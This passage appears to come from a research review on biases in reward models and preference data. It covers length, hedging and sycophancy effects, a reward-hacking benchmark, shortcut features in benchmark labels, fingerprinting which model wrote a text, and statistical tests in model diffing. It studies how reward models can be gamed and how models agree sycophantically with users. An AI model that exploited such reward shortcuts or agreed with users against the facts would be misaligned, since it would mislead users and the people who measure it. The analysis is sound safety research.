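The first two tests measure resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench measures general ability. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced most of the improvement. For RM-Mistral-7B, they account for 6 of the 8.5 points. The other 2.5 points are about 24 questions, assuming a test of 967 questions, which fits the published percentages. The evidence for targeted pairs is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where they added more than four points to the gain from ordinary pairs for both FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

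RM-Mistral's results by category make it less clear that the six features were responsible. Fine-tuning on the targeted pairs gave better results than fine-tuning on ordinary pairs for sycophancy, off-topic answers and broken reasoning. But it gave slightly worse results in the "surface" and "style" categories, which sound closest to padding and polish. A more direct check would be to add each of the six features to new answers and compare how much the score changes before and after fine-tuning.

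This training could also overcorrect. The response with the feature always loses in the targeted pairs, so a reward model may learn to penalise long answers even when the length is useful.

### Effects of length, hedging and agreement

Newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length in this way. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could change an answer's presentation without changing whether it was correct. Four of the models are recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

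To test length, they paired a correct solution to a school mathematics problem with an incorrect one of similar length, about 180 words. They replaced the correct solution with a padded version of about 480 words. To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer. To test sycophancy, they added a sentence to the user's prompt suggesting an answer, and used only questions that the reward model had got right without that sentence.

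| Reward model | Prefers the short correct solution to the wrong one | Prefers the padded correct solution to the wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
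| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |

DeBERTa failed to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it strongly favoured padded solutions. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, favoured unpadded ones. With AllenAI's model, padding a correct solution cut its chance of outscoring a wrong one from 81% to 56%. Part of the drop could come from mistakes in the padding, since a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote it.

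The correlation between length and score would have been misleading here. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.37 for AllenAI's model, meaning longer responses tended to score higher. But longer responses there may contain more useful material, whereas padding adds little besides words. The correlation also mixes responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt in another dataset, AlpacaEval, it was slightly negative (−0.06).

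The hedging test is the cleanest of the three, because the edit only adds a fixed phrase and the answer doesn't change. Movva and colleagues found that people who labelled HH-RLHF tended to reject uncertain responses, but those responses may also have been less useful. In this test, the reward models penalised the uncertainty itself. They usually scored the confident version higher even when the answer was wrong. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher less than 1% of the time. But on one dataset of factual questions, AllenAI's model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

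The reward models did not consistently distinguish between appropriate and inappropriate confidence. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the models rewarded higher confidence when the answer was correct. The correlation ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The sycophancy test is also more convincing than the agreement coefficient of Sharma and colleagues, because agreeing with the user here means choosing an answer the reward model had previously ranked below the correct one. The last column of the table is a control that shows how often each model kept the right answer when the user suggested it. Skywork-Qwen-8B did so 96% of the time, so the extra sentence rarely disrupted its ranking. DeBERTa did so only 60% of the time, so its 63% agreement with wrong suggestions may partly reflect unstable rankings.

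### Removing a preference from inside the model

Fein and colleagues also intervened on the reward models. They took the numbers that a model computes just before its final score, averaged them separately over hedged and direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents hedging. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before computing the score.

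The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 percentage points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Removing a direction for length raised AllenAI's accuracy on padded solutions from 56% to 76% and lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy by less than one point.

Removing a direction didn't work for sycophancy. On mathematics questions that AllenAI's model had answered wrongly, removing the direction for agreement cut its acceptance of correct suggestions from 96% to 28%. On questions it had answered correctly, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward models represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way. A feature can therefore clearly affect the score and still be hard to remove without losing something valuable.

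### Shortcuts in the benchmark's labels

RewardBench 2, which Fein and colleagues used to check for damage, also has regularities. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for them with *UNMASK*, which has an LLM write each candidate feature as a line of code that returns true or false. This makes scoring exact and repeatable, but it limits the features to patterns code can detect, such as words, lengths and headings. A feature counts only if its association with the label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

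In the safety subset, the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, with an *odds ratio* of 161. An odds ratio is the odds of a label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association. The proportion of examples with the feature that had the same label rounds to 1.00. When a feature separates the labels this well, a few examples can change the odds ratio greatly, so 161 indicates that the feature almost always occurs with that label but is not a precise measure of the association's strength.

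The other subsets had different regularities:

- **Focus:** length and formatting went with rejected responses, and nine of the ten top features had nothing to do with particular words.
- **Ties:** length was associated with the label, with an odds ratio of 2.0.
- **Mathematics:** the main feature was an opening that sounds like a teacher's.
- **Factuality:** the main feature was Markdown headings.
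- **Precise instruction-following:** none of 95 candidate features passed.

These results describe the benchmark's labels. The odds ratio of 161 shows what a reward model could gain by rewarding apologies, but Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on the labels, so it doesn't show that any model does this. If the preferred response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, a reward model could answer many safety questions correctly by rewarding "I'm sorry, but I can't", without recognising the harm. It would then also favour refusing harmless requests, which only a test that included such requests would reveal. The large safety gain after Movva and colleagues' label swaps could partly come from this shortcut.

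Other experiments in the same study show why a model has to be tested directly. In MNLI, a benchmark for deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, contradiction was far more likely when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no" (odds ratio 10). Yet removing this pattern did not significantly change the predictions of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, although the test used only 27 edited examples. Of the ten features tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

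Edits can also miss a feature that matters. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" predicted the label well, but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions, so Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that BERT did not use them. Their edits had to keep the review's overall meaning, though, so a negative review probably still contained other negative words. BERT may rely on such words in general without needing any particular one.

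### A preference for the style of particular models

The last bias that Fein and colleagues examined connects the score to authorship. They took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and asked how typical each response was of ten other-model styles, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For a model *m*, they calculated

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\,(s_p)$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability that *m* gives the response, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median of the other nine models removes what makes a response predictable to all of them. A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the response is more like something *m* would write.

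This measure correlated weakly with the reward, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style | Correlation with the style of its own base model |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 |
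| DeBERTa | 0.18 | not tested |

The table gives little evidence that reward models favour text resembling the output of the language model they were built from. The scores of every reward model built on a tested base model correlated more strongly with Qwen2.5-7B's style than with the style of its own base. The style of Llama-2-7B, an older model, had a correlation of −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores but 0.16 with DeBERTa's.

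Fein and colleagues describe the rewards as contaminated by style. They may be right, but they tested length and hedging by editing text and didn't do so here. Text that Qwen2.5-7B rates as likely may also be more accurate or better organised, and a reward model that scored only quality would then show the same correlation. A better test would be to have Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma each rewrite the same answers. If Qwen's versions still scored higher with the content unchanged, a chat model trained on those scores could get more reward just by sounding like Qwen.

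## Which model wrote the response

Fein and colleagues could measure reward models' preference for Qwen-like text only because language models write in recognisably different styles. Researchers study these styles with the same tools they use to study preferences, but *y* records which model wrote a response instead of which response won. The model that wrote a response is always known, whereas annotators often disagree about which response is better. So if a neural network can identify the model and a list of described features can't, the list is missing something.

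### Telling five chatbots apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on 1,000 more from each. Given a single response, it identified which of the five models wrote it 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

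These styles come largely from training. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned two copies of one base model, each on a different model's responses, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Changing only how a model samples its words made little difference, since classifiers could tell two sampling methods apart at most 60% of the time.

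Length and formatting account for little of the classifier's accuracy. For four smaller open models, asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. To find out what else identifies a model, the researchers altered the five chatbots' responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

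| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation, Markdown and other special characters | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Markdown layout only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another LLM | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

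Much of the information about which model wrote a response is in its word choice, even in its use of very common words. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models.

A paraphrase or translation can keep a response's length, its lists and the order of its points. A summary loses most of these, and accuracy on summaries was almost 40 points lower. Sun and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning identifies a model better than exact wording does.

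The table gives stronger evidence that the identifying information is redundant. A classifier does well with the original words in random order, and also with a paraphrase that replaces many of them. This redundancy makes individual coefficients hard to interpret, as with VibeCheck's overlapping features.

A classifier of this kind can only attribute text to models in its training data. When the researchers left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites other studies showing that detection can get worse on text from unfamiliar models, and that a classifier that identifies the source in one language doesn't always work in another. *Beyond Via* (2026) applies Sun and colleagues' method to newer models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that classifiers fairly often misclassify human writing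 as an LLM's.

### What readable descriptions leave out

Sun and colleagues also had ChatGPT describe the models' styles in words. It compared two models' responses to each of 35 prompts without being told who wrote them, then condensed its notes into five points per model. It described ChatGPT's responses as detailed, with headings and bold type, and Claude's as concise, with simple lists. Claude, Grok and Gemini described the detail and formatting similarly when they did the comparison. They agreed less about tone. Claude described ChatGPT's as authoritative and formal, while Grok described it as warm.

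The researchers never tested whether these descriptions could identify which model wrote a response, but the descriptions would probably fall well short of the classifier's 97.1%. Grok's description, which came from a comparison with Gemini, lists rich language, structured formatting and comprehensive content, and ChatGPT's is nearly the same. Yet the classifier told Grok and ChatGPT apart 97.7% of the time. Comparing those two directly might have produced more useful descriptions, but the prompt would still have restricted them to tone, word choice, opening lines, formatting and content.

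The closest comparison with a reported score is a logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases. It identified which model wrote a response 85.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the fine-tuned embedding model on text without special characters. Its largest weights are easy to understand, with "certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointing to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" pointing to Claude. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found a wider gap for pretrained models with 7 billion parameters. With a million training texts per model, a classifier using single words reached 49.2% accuracy, while a neural network reached 85.0%.

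Short, readable descriptions may miss much of what identifies a model, including differences that even a word-based regression can use. For example, "uses 'the' less often" is easy to understand, but an LLM comparing two responses would be unlikely to propose it, because the difference only becomes clear over many texts. Other differences may depend on combinations of words that no short phrase describes.

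Nobody has shown this directly, because these studies didn't compare a long list of described features with a neural network on the same texts. VibeCheck's described features identified the author in 80% of Arena pairs, but it compared other models and had far fewer training examples.

Some differences that identify a model are easy to put into words. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o caption the same images, and a classifier correctly identified which model wrote more than 99% of the captions. When the researchers reduced each caption to keywords, a classifier was still right for 92.9% of them, compared with 33% for guessing. The models evidently differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it. Claude's captions often describe the lighting and Gemini's the camera angle, and a judge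 could score both features.

### Finding differences with an LLM or an autoencoder

*Model diffing* is an automatic search for differences in how two models behave. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this by feeding each response to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and passing the reader's internal activity through an existing autoencoder. This autoencoder has 65,536 units, most of which already have descriptions, while the one Movva and colleagues trained on embedding differences has 32. Jiang, Sun and colleagues count how often each unit is active in each model's responses. An LLM writes new descriptions for the 200 units whose frequencies differ most and summarises them in at most ten statements, or *hypotheses*, about how the models differ. The same reader works for any pair of models because it processes only their text.

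Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models. They found that Grok-4 invited further interaction more often, by 46 percentage points, and clarified ambiguous questions more often, by 20 points. On average, their hypotheses captured larger differences than those from two pipelines that used only LLMs and cost two to eight times as much.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with a better LLM pipeline. Both pipelines received two models' responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The LLM pipeline proposes and groups differences much as VibeCheck does, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turns each group into a hypothesis. The pipeline drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

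Kempf and colleagues also changed the autoencoder pipeline. They showed the reader the prompt as well as the response, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on the question. They also raised the number of hypotheses to 40.

An LLM judge then tested each hypothesis *h* on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the judge's verdict *J* is 1 if the expected model shows more of the behaviour, −1 if the other model does, and 0 if the behaviour is absent or equally present in both. Two of the criteria come from these verdicts:

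$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts. VibeCheck's separability score and the strength metric in *Feedback Forensics* both combine the two quantities as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this hides the important distinction between how often a behaviour appears and how accurately it identifies the model. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time.

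There are three other criteria. *Interestingness* is how much a difference would matter to a practitioner if it were real, and *abstraction* is how far a hypothesis goes beyond particular words or symbols. Three LLMs rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. The *acceptance rate* is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the 1,000 prompts that produced them.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Gemma-2-9b with a version fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman, and a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview.

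| Criterion | LLM pipeline | Autoencoder pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three comparisons | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |
| Acceptance rate | usually higher | usually lower |

Kempf and colleagues describe the pipelines as similar on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. That is fair overall, although the autoencoder was nine points more accurate on Gemini. The pipelines differ most clearly in how abstract their descriptions are. For the Gemini preview, the LLM pipeline's description was "uses tables", while the autoencoder pipeline's was more pipe and hyphen characters, which Markdown uses to draw tables. Both descriptions were right, and a direct count found that the share of responses with tables had risen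 from 0.7% to 13.9%.

A higher abstraction score isn't necessarily better. The more abstract feature "uses tables" is closer to a reason someone might give for preferring an answer, but software can count pipe characters, a less abstract feature, without a judge.

A difference that identifies a model well may not be the one that matters most. The LLM pipeline found that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave shorter answers, a difference with 94.2% accuracy and 82.6% frequency. It also found that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts. Combining frequency and accuracy gives 0.73 for short answers and 0.03 for harmful advice, but a developer deciding whether to release the model should worry much more about the harmful advice.

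Neither pipeline discovered that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. The model makes this assumption when a user asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Even on those 57, both versions of Gemma made the assumption less than 7% of the time, and as with measurable preferences, no method can describe a difference that the responses don't show.

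### Testing hypotheses on new prompts

An LLM asked how two sets of responses differ will nearly always suggest something, and its suggestion may fit only the examples it saw. Testing on new prompts helps, but if researchers test many hypotheses, some will pass by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, address both problems. Their method compares a model with a modified version of itself:

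1. It groups related prompts into contexts and collects both models' responses.
2. It divides the prompts in each context into a *construction set* and a *validation set*. All responses to one prompt go into the same set, because they may be so similar that splitting them would give away the answer.
3. An LLM reads about 20 pairs of responses from the construction set and proposes one hypothesis about how the models differ.
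4. A second LLM reads the hypothesis and one response at a time from the validation set. Without knowing the author, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of one model rather than the other.
5. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether these scores separate the two models better than chance, which amounts to testing whether the AUC is above 0.5.

The test gives each hypothesis a *p*-value, the probability of a separation at least this strong if the hypothesis were useless. With 135 useless hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.05, about seven would pass anyway. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

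$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q, \qquad q = 0.05$$

The first *k* hypotheses pass. Under fairly mild assumptions, the expected share of useless hypotheses among them is at most 5%.

To check the method against known answers, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They looked for each persona in the 35 contexts that were about something else. Nearly every context produced a hypothesis that passed a strict test, but on average only 65% produced one that described the right persona. The incorrect hypotheses usually described a related but less specific trait. They separated the models with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the correct ones, so a hypothesis can reliably identify the altered model even when it misdescribes what changed.

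Pope and colleagues then studied three models with real modifications. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The second was a Llama 3 8B model whose weights they had changed directly to edit ten facts. The third was a Llama 2 7B model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three sets. Persona covers 135 behavioural traits, BOLD has prompts that may elicit stereotypes, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns show how well the hypotheses that passed separated the models in their own context and in others.

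| Modification | Prompts | Hypotheses | Passed | AUC, own context | AUC, other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Edited facts | Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Forgetting | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
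| | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

Compared with the base model, the reasoning model kept to the question more closely, identified itself as an AI more often, and rejected harm more consistently. Some of these differences might have appeared after any chatbot training. Comparing the reasoning model with an ordinary chat version of Llama would show which ones came from the reasoning traces.

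The most surprising case is the edited model, which often drifted from the prompt to Belarus, Albania or the USSR. One hypothesis that passed was that it described entertainers as political figures. The ten edits included a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania, so they had apparently affected unrelated answers. A standard test of how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No" to the Persona statements had found almost no change.

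No hypotheses about the model trained to forget Harry Potter passed on the Persona prompts, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't invent differences. On BOLD, the model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong, but even the strongest hypothesis had an AUC of only 0.644.

The test supports a hypothesis as a whole, but not each claim within it. One hypothesis about the reasoning model mentions step-by-step analysis, ethical limits and transparency together. The second LLM could have identified the model from the step-by-step analysis alone, so the hypothesis could have passed even if its other claims were wrong. Pope and colleagues separate such hypotheses into themes, such as the edited model's greater willingness to justify harm, but they haven't yet tested the themes statistically, so for now the themes are better treated as leads to follow up.

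Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, instead compare models by finding the kinds of existing text to which one model assigns a higher probability than another. Their features therefore don't describe which model wrote the text.

### Identifying a model without affecting preference

A feature can identify a model almost perfectly and have no effect on which response people prefer. Kempf and colleagues had both versions of Gemini continue a mathematics answer from the same point 20 times. The preview always put the formula between double dollar signs, and the stable version always used single ones. The dollar signs identify the version at that point, but in most interfaces the only difference a reader would see is whether the formula is on its own line or within a sentence.

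Jiang and colleagues found that Tulu 3 had learned from its training data to add "I hope it is correct" to some mathematics solutions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did so in their tests. The phrase therefore helps identify Tulu, but that doesn't show whether readers are more likely to find it honest, take it as a sign of doubt or ignore it.

Much of what identifies the model that wrote a text can have no effect on how the text is used. Tao and colleagues gave captions written by different models to text-to-image models, then trained a classifier to tell from each picture which model had written its caption. The classifier was at most about 50% accurate, where guessing would give 33%, although the captions themselves were enough to identify the model almost perfectly. The image generators evidently ignored or lost most of what distinguished each model's captions. People choosing between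 chatbot answers may also disregard many such differences. This would fit VibeCheck's finding that extra rounds of searching improved its predictions of authorship but not of votes.

A feature's large weight in a regression on authorship therefore doesn't predict the size or sign of its weight in a regression on preferences.

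## When a coefficient shows what is rewarded, and when it does not

In a regression on preferences, a feature's coefficient equals its effect on the choice only if the regression also controls for everything else that affects the choice and is correlated with the feature. A large coefficient therefore doesn't prove that anyone rewarded the feature. The studies differ in how close they come to meeting this condition, and in whether the researchers changed something and observed the effect.

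| Study | Target | Source of features | Held fixed | Predictive result | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Human choices on HH-RLHF | List of 24 from an LLM | The other 23 features | 71.3% | None |
| Zhong and colleagues | Prompts where Llama 3 won | Learned along with the weights | The other two predicates | Direction of effects only | None |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Arena votes | Differences between two models | The other nine features | 59.3% | None |
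| Findeis and colleagues (2024) | Annotators' choices | LLM explanations of single votes | Nothing | 68.5% on AlpacaEval | None |
| Movva and colleagues | Human labels | Autoencoder | Length | Average AUC 0.67 | Swapped labels, then retrained a reward model |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Choices of three LLM judges | Autoencoder | Length | AUC 0.61–0.66 | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Choices of 21 LLM judges | List of 87 | The other 86 features | 82.2% | Criteria added to the judge's prompt |
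| Reber and colleagues | Reward scores | Chosen by the researchers | Side effects common to both rewrites | – | Edited responses |
| He and colleagues | Reward scores | LLM trained on successful edits | The rest of the response, if the edit is clean | – | Edited responses, then retrained |
| Fein and colleagues | Reward scores | Chosen by the researchers | Whether the answer is correct | – | Edited text; removed directions inside the model |
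| Pope and colleagues | Which version of a model wrote a response | LLM proposals | The prompt | AUC 0.58–0.74 | Modified the model |

None of these studies changed one feature of an answer and asked people to vote again. Only reward models scored the edited answers. The evidence about what people reward therefore depends almost entirely on how well a regression can hold the other causes fixed.

### A false effect of engagement

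Suppose that one response in each pair is correct and the other isn't, and that the correct one wins 80% of the time. Engagement has no effect on anyone's vote, but the more engaging response is the correct one in 75% of pairs. The more engaging response then wins

$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.65$$

or 65% of the time. A regression that scores engagement as +1 or −1 gives it a coefficient of ln(0.65 / 0.35), which is 0.62. That is more than twice the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression, and it comes entirely from correctness.

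Adding correctness to the regression solves the problem if the scores are accurate. The correct response wins 80% of the time whether or not it is more engaging, so correctness gets a coefficient of 1.39 and engagement gets 0.

In practice, an LLM judge has to label which response is correct. Suppose its labels are right for 80% of pairs and its errors are independent of engagement.

| Judge's verdict | Share of pairs | How often the engaging response wins | Log-odds |
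|---|---|---|---|
| The engaging response is correct | 65% | 75.4% | 1.12 |
| The other response is correct | 35% | 45.7% | −0.17 |

The regression has to match both rows. In the first, the weights on engagement and on the judge's verdict add up to 1.12. In the second, the engagement weight minus the verdict weight is −0.17. This gives the verdict a weight of 0.65 and engagement a weight of 0.47, which leaves three-quarters of the false effect.

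The engagement coefficient remains because the judge is wrong in 43% of the pairs in the second row. Engagement still helps predict which response is actually correct there, so the regression gives it weight. More votes would only make the 0.47 estimate more precise.

The next table repeats the calculation for judges of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the correctness score | Coefficient on engagement |
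|---|---|
| No score included | 0.62 |
| 64% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 |

The 64% row is plausible because the judge in *Feedback Forensics* matched the researchers' own labels for factual correctness no more than 64% of the time. Including scores from a judge that accurate in a regression would remove about a twentieth of the false effect, yet researchers could still claim to have controlled for correctness.

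That judge's mistakes also tended to favour longer and more confident answers. Such a bias changes the result in ways that are hard to predict. If the judge is right in 95% of the pairs where the engaging response is correct but only 35% of the others, its overall accuracy is still 80%, but the coefficient on engagement falls to 0.15. If those rates are 99% and 20%, the coefficient is −0.12, and engagement appears to lose votes. A researcher who sees only the coefficient can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

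### Which scores of correctness?

On mathematics and logic, where a response can be plainly right or wrong, people do seem to reward correctness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* studied rationales, the written reasoning that leads to an answer, for 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model OLMo 32B each scored the rationales on the 12 attributes, and the three first authors scored a sample. For each set of scores, the team trained a model made of decision trees to predict the human choice, then ranked the attributes with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs.

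Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight combinations of dataset and scorer. Plausibility was in the top five for all four scorers on the Arena but for only one on MT-Bench.

The study defines plausibility as whether a rationale seems believable, "regardless of truth", which makes it similar to engagement in the example. Correct reasoning usually sounds believable, and LLM scores of correctness contain errors, so plausibility could rank high even if voters rewarded only correctness. Voters who can't check a proof may instead choose whichever one sounds right, and correctness would then be credited with plausibility's effect. SHAP can't separate these explanations because it explains the fitted model's predictions rather than the voters' choices.

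Some coefficients also changed sign depending on the scorer. On the Arena, conciseness in a rationale had a negative coefficient with Gemini's scores and a positive one with OLMo's. On MT-Bench, it was negative with GPT-4o's scores and positive with Gemini's and OLMo's. The votes were the same each time, so the change of sign can't reflect what voters wanted. With the researchers' scores on MT-Bench, avoiding contradictions with the problem statement had a negative coefficient. Hardly anyone can have wanted such contradictions, and with only 80 questions this result may well be noise.

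A coefficient applies to the scores used in the regression, and the phrase that labels those scores may describe them only loosely, as with many of Movva and colleagues' autoencoder units. A partial check is to have a second model or a few people score a sample of texts using only the phrase, then refit the regression with the new scores. If the coefficient's sign changes, the phrase does not yet explain the original result.

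In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers. According to *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the results show that LLMs can treat mistakes of grammar or style as worse than factual ones. Because Wu and Aji put the flaws there on purpose, they didn't need a judge to find them, so this conclusion doesn't depend on an LLM's opinion of which answer was correct.

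### Multiples of ten

Blumer and colleagues' own experiments avoid scoring errors by using very short texts. Five LLMs chose between two numbers below 1,000 or between two first names, and most of them also chose between invented cities. Software can work out exactly whether a number is prime or how many vowels a name has. For each kind of item, the researchers showed 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, such as "Which of the two numbers do you find more appealing?", giving 20,000 choices per model for each kind.

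Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of their comparisons with other numbers, depending on the model. The researchers then built *minimal pairs*, in which one feature differs and the rest stay as constant as possible. In those pairs, multiples of ten won 81% to 85% of the time.

These results conflict because the raw win rate also reflects other differences between multiples of ten and other numbers. For example, multiples of ten are never prime, and the models preferred primes. Their digits also tend to add up to less, and most of the models preferred larger digit sums.

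A regression on the original choices separated the features fairly well. It predicted the win rates in the new minimal pairs with an average error of 5.1 percentage points for numbers and 7.8 for names. To predict the results for multiples of ten, it presumably had to give them a clearly positive weight even though they did poorly in the original choices. This is the best evidence in any of the studies that a regression can recover effects without being fitted to direct tests of them. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the features had no scoring error and a list of a dozen features misses few properties of a number.

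Even here, it is unclear what the 81% to 85% measures. A number is a multiple of ten exactly when it is a multiple of both two and five, and those were separate features in the regression. If only one of two numbers is a multiple of ten, they must also differ on at least one of the other two features. Comparing 250 with 255 changes whether the number is even, and comparing 250 with 252 changes whether it is a multiple of five. The other features therefore cannot all be held fixed, and the result depends on which one the researchers allowed to change.

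The same problem occurs in chatbot answers, though less cleanly. If headings and bullet points always appeared together, a regression could estimate only the sum of their coefficients. A sum of 0.4 could be 0.2 for each, 0.4 and 0, or 1.4 and −1.0, and all three splits would predict equally well. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Their combined effect can still be estimated quite precisely, so it is often the better number to report.

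### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The most widely used regression of this kind adjusts the Arena's own ranking. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β, and the difference between two strengths is the log-odds that the first model wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers:

$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

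The features are the length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of Markdown headings, bold passages and lists. Each *z* starts as a relative difference,

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

where *a* and *b* are the values for the two answers. For 520 tokens against 500, this is 0.02, and for 40 against 20 it is 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. A final step puts the four features on a common scale. The new ranking then uses the β's from this larger regression.

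| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

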